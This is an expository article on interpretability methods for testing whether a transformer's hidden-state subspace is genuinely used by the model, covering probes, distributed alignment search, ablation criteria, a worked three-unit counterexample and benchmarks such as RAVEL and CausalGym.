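# When Is a Hidden-State Subspace Used by the Model's Own Computation?

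## Hidden states, subspaces and five meanings of "used by the model"

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. It revises these lists layer by layer and uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, a vector $h$ with $d$ entries. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, $d$ is 768; in large models it can be in the tens of thousands.

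Researchers often suspect that a small part of this vector carries a particular piece of information. They can train such a part directly, adjusting it until edits to it change the model's output as they wish. Successful edits don't show that the model relies on the same part when nobody edits anything. Researchers also mean several different things by "relies on".

Grammatical number is a convenient example, largely because it has only two values and a visible effect. In English, it changes the form of the verb, as in "the boy goes" and "the boys go". *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", where a plural noun stands between a singular subject and its verb. To prefer "goes" to "go", a model needs the number of "boy" and has to disregard that of "keys". *Verb Conjugation in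 Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) also studies grammatical number. Both papers deal with BERT, which fills in masked words, but the reasoning also applies to models that predict the next word.

### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer has two sorts of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks made of neurons) transform the state at a single position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out how these components communicate. None of them replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, so the state at any depth is a running sum, which they call the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the sum for position $i$ on arrival at layer $\ell$:

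$$h_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is a learned vector for the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a vector for its position (some models have none), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added. The equation is exact, so everything in a hidden state comes from an identifiable term. Because the terms are added together, a head in layer 2 can directly affect an MLP in layer 20. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this to justify drawing connections between non-adjacent layers.

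A component reads the hidden state $h$ by multiplying it by a weight matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, and computes only with the result. It writes by multiplying what it computes by a second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, and adding the product to the residual stream. An attention head has three reading matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The first two determine which positions the head attends to, and the third determines what it carries over from them. A single MLP neuron reads one number, $r^\top h$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $g$, and writes $g(r^\top h)\,w$, a multiple of a fixed vector $w$. Models also rescale the state just before each reading (layer normalisation). Elhage and colleagues fold this step into the weights, up to a scaling factor that varies with the input.

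Because of this design, if we rotated the whole $d$-dimensional space and every reading and writing matrix to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The 212th entry of a hidden state therefore has no special status, and it is natural to look for information in directions, which may involve all the entries at once.

### Subspaces, projections and swaps

A $d \times k$ matrix $P$ represents a $k$-dimensional subspace. Its columns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so $P^\top P = I$. The $k$ numbers $P^\top h$ are the coordinates of the hidden state $h$ in the subspace. The projection $PP^\top h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace, written as a $d$-dimensional vector, and $h - PP^\top h$ is the part that lies outside.

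For example, let $d = 3$, with the state $h = (2, 1, 5)$ and the single direction $p = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The coordinate is $p^\top h = 3/\sqrt{2}$, the projection is $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0.5, -0.5, 5)$. For subject number, the ideal direction would give singular subjects coordinates around one value and plural subjects coordinates around another.

Splitting the state in this way allows an experimenter to change one part and keep the other. An interchange intervention runs the model on a base input but replaces the subspace's value with the value it has on a second input, the source:

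$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

If the state above is the base and the source state is $(1, -2, 4)$, whose projection on $p$ is $(-0.5, -0.5, 0)$, the patched state is $(0, -1, 5)$. Neither input produced this vector, but the model continues its computation from it as it would from a state it had computed itself. When $k = d$, the projection is the whole state, so the intervention is whole-state patching and there is no subspace to choose.

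### Where candidate subspaces come from

The oldest recipe is the linear probe, a classifier that someone trains on stored hidden states with labels attached. For number, Lasri and colleagues define it as

$$p(\text{singular} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h + c)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $c$ is a constant and $\theta$ is the learned vector. Scaled to length 1, $\theta$ is a candidate direction. To get several, they follow an established procedure: train a probe, project its direction out of all the states with $I - \theta\theta^\top / \lVert\theta\rVert^2$, train another probe on what is left, and go on until no probe can recover the label. The verb that the model goes on to predict plays no part in any of this.

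Taking the difference of class means finds a direction with even less computation. For grammatical number, this is the average hidden state over sentences with plural subjects minus the average over sentences with singular ones. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) class it among the "optimization-free" steering vectors, which a user adds to the hidden state to push the output towards some concept. They contrast these with vectors trained by gradient descent on the output. Both kinds are added as $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength, but only the trained kind gets its direction from its effect on the output.

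Distributed alignment search (DAS) also trains on the effect, but under a restriction. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) begin with a hypothesised causal model, a small program that might describe what the network does. For subject-verb agreement, the program could determine the subject's number, then choose the matching verb form. The experimenter fixes a layer, a token position and a dimension $k$, and starts from a random $P$. Training then repeats a short loop.

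1. Draw a base and a source, say "The boy that holds the keys" and "The girls near the door".
2. Work out from the causal model what the output would be if the base sentence had the source's subject number. Here the label is "go".
3. Run the network on the source and store its hidden state; run it on the base, put $\hat h$ in place of the hidden state there, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the label, and move $P$ a small step in the direction that makes the label more probable. The columns of $P$ stay perpendicular and the network's own weights stay as they are.

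Geiger and colleagues learn a rotation of the entire space and swap the first $k$ rotated coordinates, which for one variable comes to the same thing. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the loss in a compact form. With $N$ training pairs and $c_n$ the label that the causal model assigns to the $n$-th, it is

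$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\big(c_n \mid x_n, \hat h_n\big)$$

where $x_n$ is the base input and $\hat h_n$ its patched state. The score that researchers then report is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output equals $c_n$, preferably on pairs that training did not include. A two-valued concept sets a high floor for this score. If half of the sources agree in number with their base, an edit that does nothing at all matches the label on that half, provided the model gets the verb right unaided.

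LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning, has a different purpose. It is a way of adapting a model to a task cheaply, and *ReFT* (2024) derives it from the interchange formula by changing one term:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$ has $k$ perpendicular rows of length 1, so it has the same form as $P^\top$. Multiplying both sides by $R$ gives $R\,\Phi(h) = Wh + b$. The edit replaces the subspace's $k$ coordinates with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. An interchange intervention would instead use $R h_{\text{source}}$, the coordinates the model produced on another sentence. Here, gradient descent learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ together with $R$ to make the task's right answers more probable, while the model's weights stay frozen.

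That objective does not refer to the unedited model. It includes no source input, no causal model and no penalty for using directions that the model leaves idle, so a LoReFT subspace does not establish how the model computes by itself. Because $W$ acts on the whole of $h$, an edit trained to improve agreement could read the subject's number from one set of directions and change the verb through another set, where the unedited model never encoded number. Training does favour directions to which later components respond, since otherwise the loss would not fall, and $R$ may happen to land on a subspace that the model uses, but showing this would take a different kind of evidence.

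### Decodable, usable, used

Three claims about a subspace are easy to confuse. Information is *decodable* from a subspace if some classifier can recover it from $P^\top h$. A subspace is *usable* for control if some edit inside it changes the output in the intended way. The model *uses* the subspace if, on ordinary inputs, its own computation passes information through the subspace to the output. A probe supports the first claim, and LoReFT supports the second. DAS gives evidence for a stricter form of the second, because it may insert only values that the model has produced. Its users generally hope to establish the third.

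Lasri and colleagues call an encoding spurious if a probe can extract the property from it but the model does not use it when predicting, and functional if the model does. On their account, extractability is necessary for use, because if the hidden states at some layer held no trace of the subject's number, nothing computed from those states could depend on it. But it is not sufficient, because a hidden state carries much information about the sentence that does not affect the next verb, and a good classifier will find number wherever it is encoded, whether or not the model uses it.

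A subspace can be usable for changing a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that manipulating a model's behaviour and attributing that behaviour to a subspace are separate aims, because a single trained direction can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The disconnected direction varies with the input, but nothing relevant reads it. The dormant direction could change the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. They would like a patch to work if and only if the subspace faithfully represents the concept in the model's computation.

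### Five criteria

No single measurement establishes that equivalence, so researchers have tested several conditions, each giving "used" a different precise meaning. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, and $f(x;\, h \leftarrow h')$ is its output when $h'$ replaces the hidden state at the chosen layer and position.

*Interchange sufficiency* is the condition that DAS optimises. For pairs of base and source inputs,

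$$f(x_{\text{base}};\, h \leftarrow \hat h) = c(x_{\text{base}}, x_{\text{source}})$$

where $c$ is the output that the causal model predicts. It answers the question whether the subspace's value is enough to carry the concept's effect from one input to another: after the swap, does the verb follow the source's subject? Geiger and colleagues treat the condition as a matter of degree, with IIA as the measure of how closely the causal model approximates the network. The word "sufficient" has a narrow sense here. The rest of the base state is still in place, and the subspace may do its work only in combination with it.

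*Ablation necessity* turns on removal. One replaces the subspace's content with something uninformative,

$$\tilde h = h - PP^\top (h - a)$$

where $a$ is zero, the average hidden state, or the hidden state on some unrelated input. If $s$ scores an output as right or wrong, the condition is that the average of $s(f(x)) - s(f(x;\, h \leftarrow \tilde h))$ over inputs is large, and clearly larger than for a random subspace of the same dimension. Can the model still conjugate the verb without this part of its state? With the third choice of $a$ the edit is the same as an interchange intervention and only the scoring differs: sufficiency demands one particular new answer, while necessity demands only that the old one suffer. The size of the drop matters too. Hao distinguishes behaviour that a linear encoding merely influences from behaviour that it determines, and a small drop supports no more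 than influence. A missing drop is harder to interpret. As Makelov and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same feature in a second place, or have backup components that become active only when the first route fails.

A subspace is *read* if changing the state within it changes what some later component receives once that component's weights have acted on the state:

$$W_{\text{in}}^{(c)} P \neq 0 \quad \text{for some component } c \text{ after the site}$$

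This condition concerns whether any downstream component could respond to the subspace, which can be determined from the weights alone. These components include attention heads at later token positions, which read from this position through $W_K$ and $W_V$. (Changing the subspace also changes the length of $h$, and so, through layer normalisation, the scale of every component's input, but the condition ignores this effect.) The condition is weak if taken literally, because hardly any direction is ignored by every neuron in an MLP layer, which typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Attention heads are more selective. In GPT-2 small, each head reads through matrices with 64 rows, so each matrix sends at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero. Comparing the size of $W_{\text{in}}P$ with its size for a random subspace is therefore more informative than checking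 that it is not zero. Even a large value shows only that a component reads the subspace, not whether the verb depends on the result.

For a subspace to be *written*, components before the site must add varying amounts to it on ordinary text:

$$\operatorname{Var}_x\big(P^\top \Delta_c(x)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for some component } c \text{ before the site}$$

with the variance over a sample of natural inputs, and with the token embedding counting as a component. The question is whether the model puts anything there by itself. Variation is essential, because a component that adds the same amount on every input tells later components nothing about whether the subject was singular or plural. As with reading, the amount matters more than the fact, and for a claim about number the variation has to go with number. The weights are of limited help. Wang separates the channels that the weights permit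 from the traffic that a body of text sends through them, and only the traffic counts as writing. One should also check the total, $P^\top h$, since two components may write opposite amounts and leave the sum nearly constant. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some heads and neurons do clear information from the stream in roughly this way.

The remaining criterion, being *faithful on natural inputs*, has two parts. On unedited runs, the subspace's value should predict what the model does. Suppose $\tau$ is a fixed rule that turns the coordinates into "singular" or "plural", and $g$ is the causal model's step from number to verb form. Then

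$$f(x) = g\big(\tau(P^\top h(x))\big)$$

should hold for most ordinary $x$. Sentences that the model gets wrong are the telling ones. If it prefers "go" after "The boy that holds the keys", a subspace that governs the verb ought to hold the value for plural on that sentence. If it holds the value for singular, either the mistake arose later or the verb depends on something else.

The second part concerns the edited runs that the other evidence depends on. The patched states $\hat h$ should come from the same distribution as the states $h$ that the model reaches by itself. Grant and colleagues compare the two sets using, among other measures, the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. Their baseline is the distance between natural states and other natural states. They call states outside the natural distribution divergent.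 Some divergent states are harmless because the displacement doesn't affect later computation. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and if the model then produces the verb that the causal model predicts, the intervention still counts as a success under IIA.

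## A three-unit network tested against all five criteria

Several of these criteria can agree on a direction that, on the most obvious reading, does none of the work. Makelov and colleagues constructed a network small enough to show this by hand. It takes in one number $x$, computes a hidden state with three entries, or units, and returns one number $y$:

$$h = x\,a, \quad a = (1, 0, 1), \qquad y = w \cdot h, \quad w = (0, 2, 1)$$

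The vector $a$ determines how the input sets the state, and $w$ determines how the state sets the output. An input of 1 gives the state $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output $0 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$. In general the state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $x$, so the network copies its input. Under the causal model to be tested, swapping in the value from a source input $x'$ should change the output from $x$ to $x'$.

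### Disconnected and dormant directions

Unit 1 receives the input, but its weight in $w$ is 0, so it is disconnected, meaning that changing its value doesn't change the output. Disconnected directions are common in layers with more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 neuron values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space are disconnected from everything that follows.

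Unit 2 is the dormant unit, because it stays at 0 for every input even though its output weight of 2 is the largest in the network. Dormancy depends on the set of inputs, so a direction that is dormant on one kind of text could be active on another.

Unit 3 receives $x$ and passes it on, so most people would identify it as the part of the network that carries the computation.

The fourth direction to test is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of the disconnected unit and the dormant one, with no contribution from unit 3.

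### The scores

An interchange intervention along a direction $d$ of length 1 produces the state $x\,a + (x' - x)(d \cdot a)\,d$. Multiplying by $w$ gives the output:

$$y = x + (x' - x)\,(w \cdot d)(d \cdot a)$$

The interchange effect is the product $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot a)$. When it is 0, the output stays at $x$, and when it is 1, the output becomes $x'$, as the causal model requires. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) derive the same product as an approximation for trained language models, but it is exact for this network. The last column of the table shows the hidden state after a swap from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$.

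| Direction $d$ | Interchange effect $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot a)$ | Output after zero ablation | Read strength $\lvert w \cdot d \rvert$ | Written strength $\lvert a \cdot d \rvert$ | State after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (disconnected) | 0 | $x$ | 0 | 1 | $(5, 0, 1)$ |
| Unit 2 (dormant) | 0 | $x$ | 2 | 0 | $(1, 0, 1)$ |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $(1, 0, 5)$ |
| $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 0 | $\sqrt{2}$ | $1/\sqrt{2}$ | $(3, 2, 1)$ |

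Units 1 and 2 each fail the tests one would expect them to fail, but $v$ passes every test that unit 3 passes. Swapping along $v$ changes the output to $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the source's value, so its interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%. Removing $v$ from the state $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and an output of 0, as if the network had lost its input. Unit 3 still holds the right value in that state, but the ablation has lowered unit 2 to $-0.5$, which is multiplied by its weight of 2 to give $-1$ and cancels unit 3's contribution.

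Comparing read and written strengths with those of a random direction doesn't help either. In three dimensions, a random direction has an average read strength of about 1.12 and an average written strength of about 0.71. The direction $v$ is read more than average and written exactly the average amount, while unit 3 is read slightly less.

The direction $v$ also meets the first part of faithfulness, which requires the value on unedited runs to predict the output. Its coordinate on a natural state is $x/\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying this by $\sqrt{2}$ always gives the output. Unit 1 also predicts the output perfectly, even though it has no influence on it. The candidates could differ in how well they predict the output on inputs where the network makes mistakes, but this network never makes any.

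The effect of $v$ is not suspiciously strong either. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, it only equals the effect of replacing the whole hidden state, which is exactly 1. Infinitely many other directions have an effect of 1, so a search that tests only whether the output becomes $x'$ does not favor unit 3.

### What gives $v$ away

The read strength of $v$ comes entirely from unit 2, and its written strength comes entirely from unit 1, which the network never reads. Swapping along either unit alone therefore doesn't change the output. A swap along $v$ does, because it measures a difference in unit 1 and adds half of it to each of these two units. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two units maximizes this effect. If the direction makes an angle $\alpha$ with unit 1, its effect in this network is $2 \cos\alpha \sin\alpha$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at 45 degrees. The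 output weight of 2 makes up for the halving; with a weight of 1, the best mixture would move the output only halfway.

The direction $u = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is perpendicular to $v$ and lies in the same plane. Since $w \cdot u = -\sqrt{2}$ and $u \cdot a = 1/\sqrt{2}$, the effect of $u$ is $-1$. Swapping both directions is the same as swapping units 1 and 2 and has an effect of 0, so enlarging the subspace from $v$ to the plane that contains it removes the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the general rule that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, exactly in a linear network and approximately in others. Here the sum is $0 + 0 + 1$ over the three units and $1 - 1 + 1$ over $v$, $u$ and unit 3. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, read the example in this second way, as a network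 that copies its input by computing $x - x + x$.

Swapping $v$ and unit 3 together shows the double counting. If they were two descriptions of one carrier, the output should be 5, but the swap gives the state $(3, 2, 5)$ and an output of 9.

Finally, a swap along $v$ works only by moving unit 2 from 0, its value on every natural input, to 2, which no input to this network could produce. Producing an unnatural state is not enough reason to reject an intervention, because a swap along unit 3 produces one as well. Units 1 and 3 are equal in every natural state, but not in $(1, 0, 5)$. The swap along unit 3 leaves unit 1 at its old value, which the output ignores, whereas after the swap along $v$ the output depends directly on the unnatural value of unit 2.

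Distance from natural states alone ranks the swaps along unit 3 and $v$ the wrong way round. Natural states lie on the line through $(1, 0, 1)$. For each unit of difference between $x$ and $x'$, a swap along unit 3 lands 0.71 away from that line, and a swap along $v$ lands 0.61 away. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen report something similar for language models in which they had planted pathways that ordinary prompts do not activate. On a task about the gender of pronouns, successful swaps that depended on a planted pathway tended to land closer to natural states than other successful swaps.

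It is more promising to ask whether the displacement matters for later computation, as Grant and colleagues do to separate harmless from harmful divergence, but this takes some care. The natural state for the source input is $(5, 0, 5)$. The swap along unit 3 misses it by $(-4, 0, 0)$ and the swap along $v$ by $(-2, 2, -4)$, and $w$ maps both differences to 0. The first difference is only in unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, while the second produces errors of $+4$ and $-4$ that cancel. Both swaps would therefore count as harmless if we checked only the total.

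If the patched state must be natural, the only direction with any effect is $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction of $a$ itself, rather than unit 3. A swap along it gives exactly $(5, 0, 5)$ and has an effect of 1. This direction passes all five criteria as stated, although the disconnected unit 1 accounts for half of its squared length. The strictest version of the fifth criterion therefore picks out everything that varies together with $x$, without identifying which part of it the output reads.

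### The verdict depends on the choice of units

All this takes for granted that the three units are the right pieces into which to divide the state. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix what happens with another choice. Take $v$ as the first axis and, as the other two,

$$d_2 = (-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}, \qquad d_3 = (-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$$

The directions $d_2$ and $d_3$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. In the new coordinates, $v$ is the carrier. $d_2$ is disconnected because $w \cdot d_2 = 0$, so activity along it doesn't affect the output. $d_3$ is dormant because $a \cdot d_3 = 0$, so the input doesn't cause any activity along it.

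The evidence against $v$ also applies to unit 3. Unit 3 is a mixture of $d_2$ and $d_3$, neither of which has any effect alone. Its companion in their plane is again $u$, which has an effect of $-1$. A swap along unit 3 also moves the coordinate on $d_3$ to $4/\sqrt{3}$, although that coordinate is 0 on every natural input.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between disconnected, dormant and faithful directions is artificial in this example. They defend it for transformers by arguing that some parts of a transformer shouldn't be mixed. Turning their GPT-2 examples into carriers in the same way would require combining the activations of an MLP layer with those of the residual stream that bypasses it, and researchers have often found that different components do different kinds of work. This premise seems reasonable, but it is an additional assumption that the numbers in the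 table don't establish.

One could avoid choosing axes by splitting a direction into the part that affects the output and the part that does not. In practice, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that later weights send to zero, then test whether a swap along the remainder still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to unit 3. Removing the part that $w$ sends to zero leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along this vector retains 20% of the effect, taking the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine one. The same calculation for $v$ leaves 40%, so $v$ scores better than unit 3 on this measure.

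These percentages also depend on the length of the remaining vector, which is less than 1 and so weakens the swap. Rescaled to length 1, both remainders become $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, which has an effect of 1. Wu and colleagues expect in a footnote that this rescaling would increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. Because the network has only one output, it reads only one direction, so the rescaled test cannot distinguish any two candidates.

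### Why interchange and ablation agree here

The columns for interchange and zero ablation match row by row, and this is no coincidence. Zero ablation along $d$ subtracts $x(d \cdot a)\,d$ from the state, so the output becomes

$$y = x - x\,(w \cdot d)(d \cdot a)$$

Setting the subspace component to zero changes the output by the same coefficient as the interchange, multiplied by $-x$ instead of $x' - x$. Replacing the component with its value on a fixed reference input $x_0$ makes the multiplier $x_0 - x$. For a subspace of any dimension, the shared coefficient is $w^\top P P^\top a$. The tests for sufficiency and necessity therefore measure the same number in this network, so passing both is no stronger evidence than passing either one.

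When the two disagree in a real model, something must have broken this equality. Non-linearity can do it. Suppose the output counted unit 2 only when it is positive, so that $y = 2\max(0, h_2) + h_3$. Nothing changes on natural inputs, where unit 2 is 0. The swap along $v$ from 5 into 1 still gives 5. But zero ablation now leaves the output at 1, because unit 2 goes to $-0.5$ and no longer counts. The direction $v$ passes the interchange test and fails the ablation test, and in this case the disagreement is useful, since it exposes a pathway that works in one direction only. (A swap from 1 into 5 would have exposed it too, by leaving the output at 5.)

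The choice of baseline can also have the opposite effect. Suppose unit 2 equals 3 on every input instead of 0, and we subtract 6 from the output to compensate. The network still copies $x$, and swapping unit 2 between two inputs still does nothing because its value is the same on both. But setting unit 2 to zero changes the output from $x$ to $x - 6$. An experimenter who ran only zero ablations would conclude that the network needs unit 2 to transmit its input, when it only needs the unit to stay at 3. Replacing the unit's value with its average has no effect, which agrees with the swap result.

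The remaining possibility is that a later component compensates. A backup unit might supply $x$ whenever unit 3 falls to zero. Ablating unit 3 would then leave the output unchanged, while swapping in a 5 would still produce a 5, because the backup is inactive when unit 3 is nonzero. The backup must be non-linear, since a fixed linear route from input to output would contribute on every run, whether or not unit 3 was zero.

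## Interchange experiments: can the subspace carry the concept's effect?

In the three-unit network, the direction $v$ passed the interchange test as easily as unit 3 did. Most claims that a model uses a subspace still rely on interchange experiments. The argument for these experiments comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a small, readable program correctly simplifies a large network.

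### Why a swap asks more than a probe

Geiger and colleagues state the definition in terms of interventions. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network $\mathcal{N}$ into values of the variables in the program $\mathcal{A}$. The program abstracts the network if, for every input $x$ and every edit that sets a part $I$ of the network to a value $i$,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

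On the left side, we edit the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the edit, then run the program. If the two sides always agree, someone who has only the program can predict what the network will do, even after an edit. Networks trained on complicated tasks are unlikely to meet this standard exactly, so researchers report a graded score, IIA.

A tiny network from the same paper shows what this adds to probing. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1, through two hidden neurons:

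$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The output is "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we suspect that neuron 1 holds $x_1$. A probe would support this, since neuron 1 is 0.94 or 0.60 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0 or $-0.34$ when $x_1 = 0$. A threshold of 0.3 therefore recovers $x_1$ without error.

Take $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 1)$ as the source, and swap neuron 1. The program takes $x_1 = 1$ from the source and $x_2 = 1$ from the base, so it outputs "true". In the network, neuron 1 is 0.60 from the source and neuron 2 is 0.94 from the base. These sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The outputs differ because part of the effect of $x_1$ runs through neuron 2, which the swap did not change. The coordinate along the direction $(0.94, 0.34)$ is exactly $x_1$, so a swap along that direction gives the right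 output for every pair. DAS is designed to find rotations that isolate directions like this one.

But neuron 1 fails on only one of the sixteen possible pairs, so its IIA is 94%. An edit that does nothing would score 75%. So even in a network with two neurons, the wrong direction can have an IIA above 90%.

### From sixteen neurons to seven billion parameters

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, each object a random vector, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They trained a three-layer network to do this perfectly, then tested several programs against it. One checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Another checks only the left pair and leaves the rest to the final step. A third copies the first object and does everything else in the final step. All three give the right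 answer on every input, so only swaps can distinguish them.

The table shows the IIA for a network with sixteen neurons per layer and eight dimensions for each variable.

| Variables in the program | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left match only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Giving each of the two variables eight dimensions fills the whole layer, but two dimensions each were enough to reach 0.97. A search over groups of individual neurons never exceeded 0.60 for the same program. These numbers are the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the training pairs, so they are better evidence of whether a fitting rotation exists than of how well it works on new inputs.

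They also tested whether the subspace for the left match could be split into parts. If it merely stored the two objects side by side, a second rotation inside it should find a smaller subspace that carries the first object's identity. The best attempt reached 0.51, which is chance, so at that layer the network seems to have computed the match itself.

The language task gave a different result. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and BERT has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. Being in a taxi entails being in a car, but negation reverses the relation, so not playing sitars doesn't entail not playing instruments. Geiger and colleagues looked for a variable recording whether one word entails the other, and found a subspace for it with an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9, at the special token from which BERT makes its classification.

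A second rotation could split this subspace almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, into one part for each word's identity. So the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between "taxi" and "car" actually held the two words, and the model had yet to compute their relation. This is a serious limitation of the interchange test, because the subspace had already scored perfectly on it. A swap that carries over the source's two words also carries over their relation, whether or not the model has computed it yet.

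Scaling this up required a way to choose the number of dimensions, because DAS has to be run again for each candidate $k$. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, let gradient descent choose it. Their method, Boundless DAS, rotates the hidden state and gives the $i$-th rotated coordinate a weight

$$m_i = \sigma\Big(\frac{i - b_0}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{b_1 - i}{\beta}\Big)$$

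where $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the boundaries of the subspace and $\sigma$ is the squashing function from the probe. The patched coordinate is a blend, with a share $m_i$ from the source and the rest from the base. During training the constant $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, so that each weight ends up at 0 or 1 and the blend turns into an ordinary swap.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. Given a price bracket and an amount, it had to answer "yes" only if the amount lay inside the bracket, and it was right 85% of the time. They compared four programs, which swaps can distinguish. For example, the base might have the bracket 1.30 to 8.55 and the amount 3.50, and the source the bracket 2.00 to 7.00 and the amount 1.00. If the model stores whether the amount is above the lower limit, the swap replaces the base's "yes" with the source's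 "no", and the answer becomes "no". If it stores the bracket itself, the swap brings in 2.00 to 7.00, which still contains 3.50, so the answer stays "yes".

The program that checks the lower limit and the one that checks both limits reached an IIA of at least 0.85, against about 0.50 for a random rotation. The program that stores the bracket and the one that measures the distance to its midpoint peaked at around 0.72, against about 0.60 for a random rotation. This comparison is a strength of the design because all four programs were tested on the same network with the same search. But the two rejected programs still closed about half the gap between their random-rotation baseline and the model's accuracy. An IIA above the model's accuracy is also a little awkward. Wu and colleagues attribute it to swaps that leave the model in a better state than it reached by itself, which may be harmless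 but means the edit is doing something the model was not.

### Stricter tests

These experiments do not show what else a swap changes, or how much of the effect comes from the search rather than from the model. Later benchmarks address both problems.

Huang and colleagues designed *RAVEL* (2024) to test whether a method can change one attribute of a thing without changing its other attributes. *SAEBench* (2025), which reuses the test, gives the example of taking part of the hidden state for "Tokyo" and inserting it into a prompt about Paris. The model should now answer Japan when asked for the country, but still answer French when asked for the language. The Cause metric measures the intended changes, the Isolation metric measures how well the other attributes are preserved, and the final score is the average of the two.

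A subspace that carried the whole identity of the city would pass the first half of this test and fail the second. The BERT subspace that turned out to hold two words would presumably have done the same. The average needs careful interpretation, because an edit that does nothing (perfect isolation, no intended effect) and an edit that copies everything about Tokyo (the full intended effect, no isolation) would both score near 0.5. Huang and colleagues originally compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B, and DAS scored best once they trained it with a multi-task objective.

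To find out how much the search contributes, one can run it where there is nothing to find. In *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts do this with control tasks. The inputs keep their division into two classes, such as singular and plural, but the right continuations become the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". No language model has learned to say "dog" after singular subjects, so whatever success DAS has here comes from its own flexibility. They subtract the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one and call the difference selectivity. (A later re-analysis compares CausalGym's scores with those of whole-state patching.)

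Another control is a network with random weights. Traces of the input still pass through it, but it has learned neither an encoding of number nor a link from it to the output. A control task removes only that link and leaves the model's encoding in place. According to Arora and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that a variant of DAS produced substantial effects with both controls.

Geiger and colleagues had run a check of this kind on hierarchical equality. IIA stayed at chance in small random networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen-dimensional input. They took this as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The results from small networks support that conclusion, but those from large networks count against it, because more neurons give the search more accidental structure to exploit. This baseline is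 also much more demanding than the Alpaca study's random rotation, which measures how well an *untrained* subspace does in a trained model.

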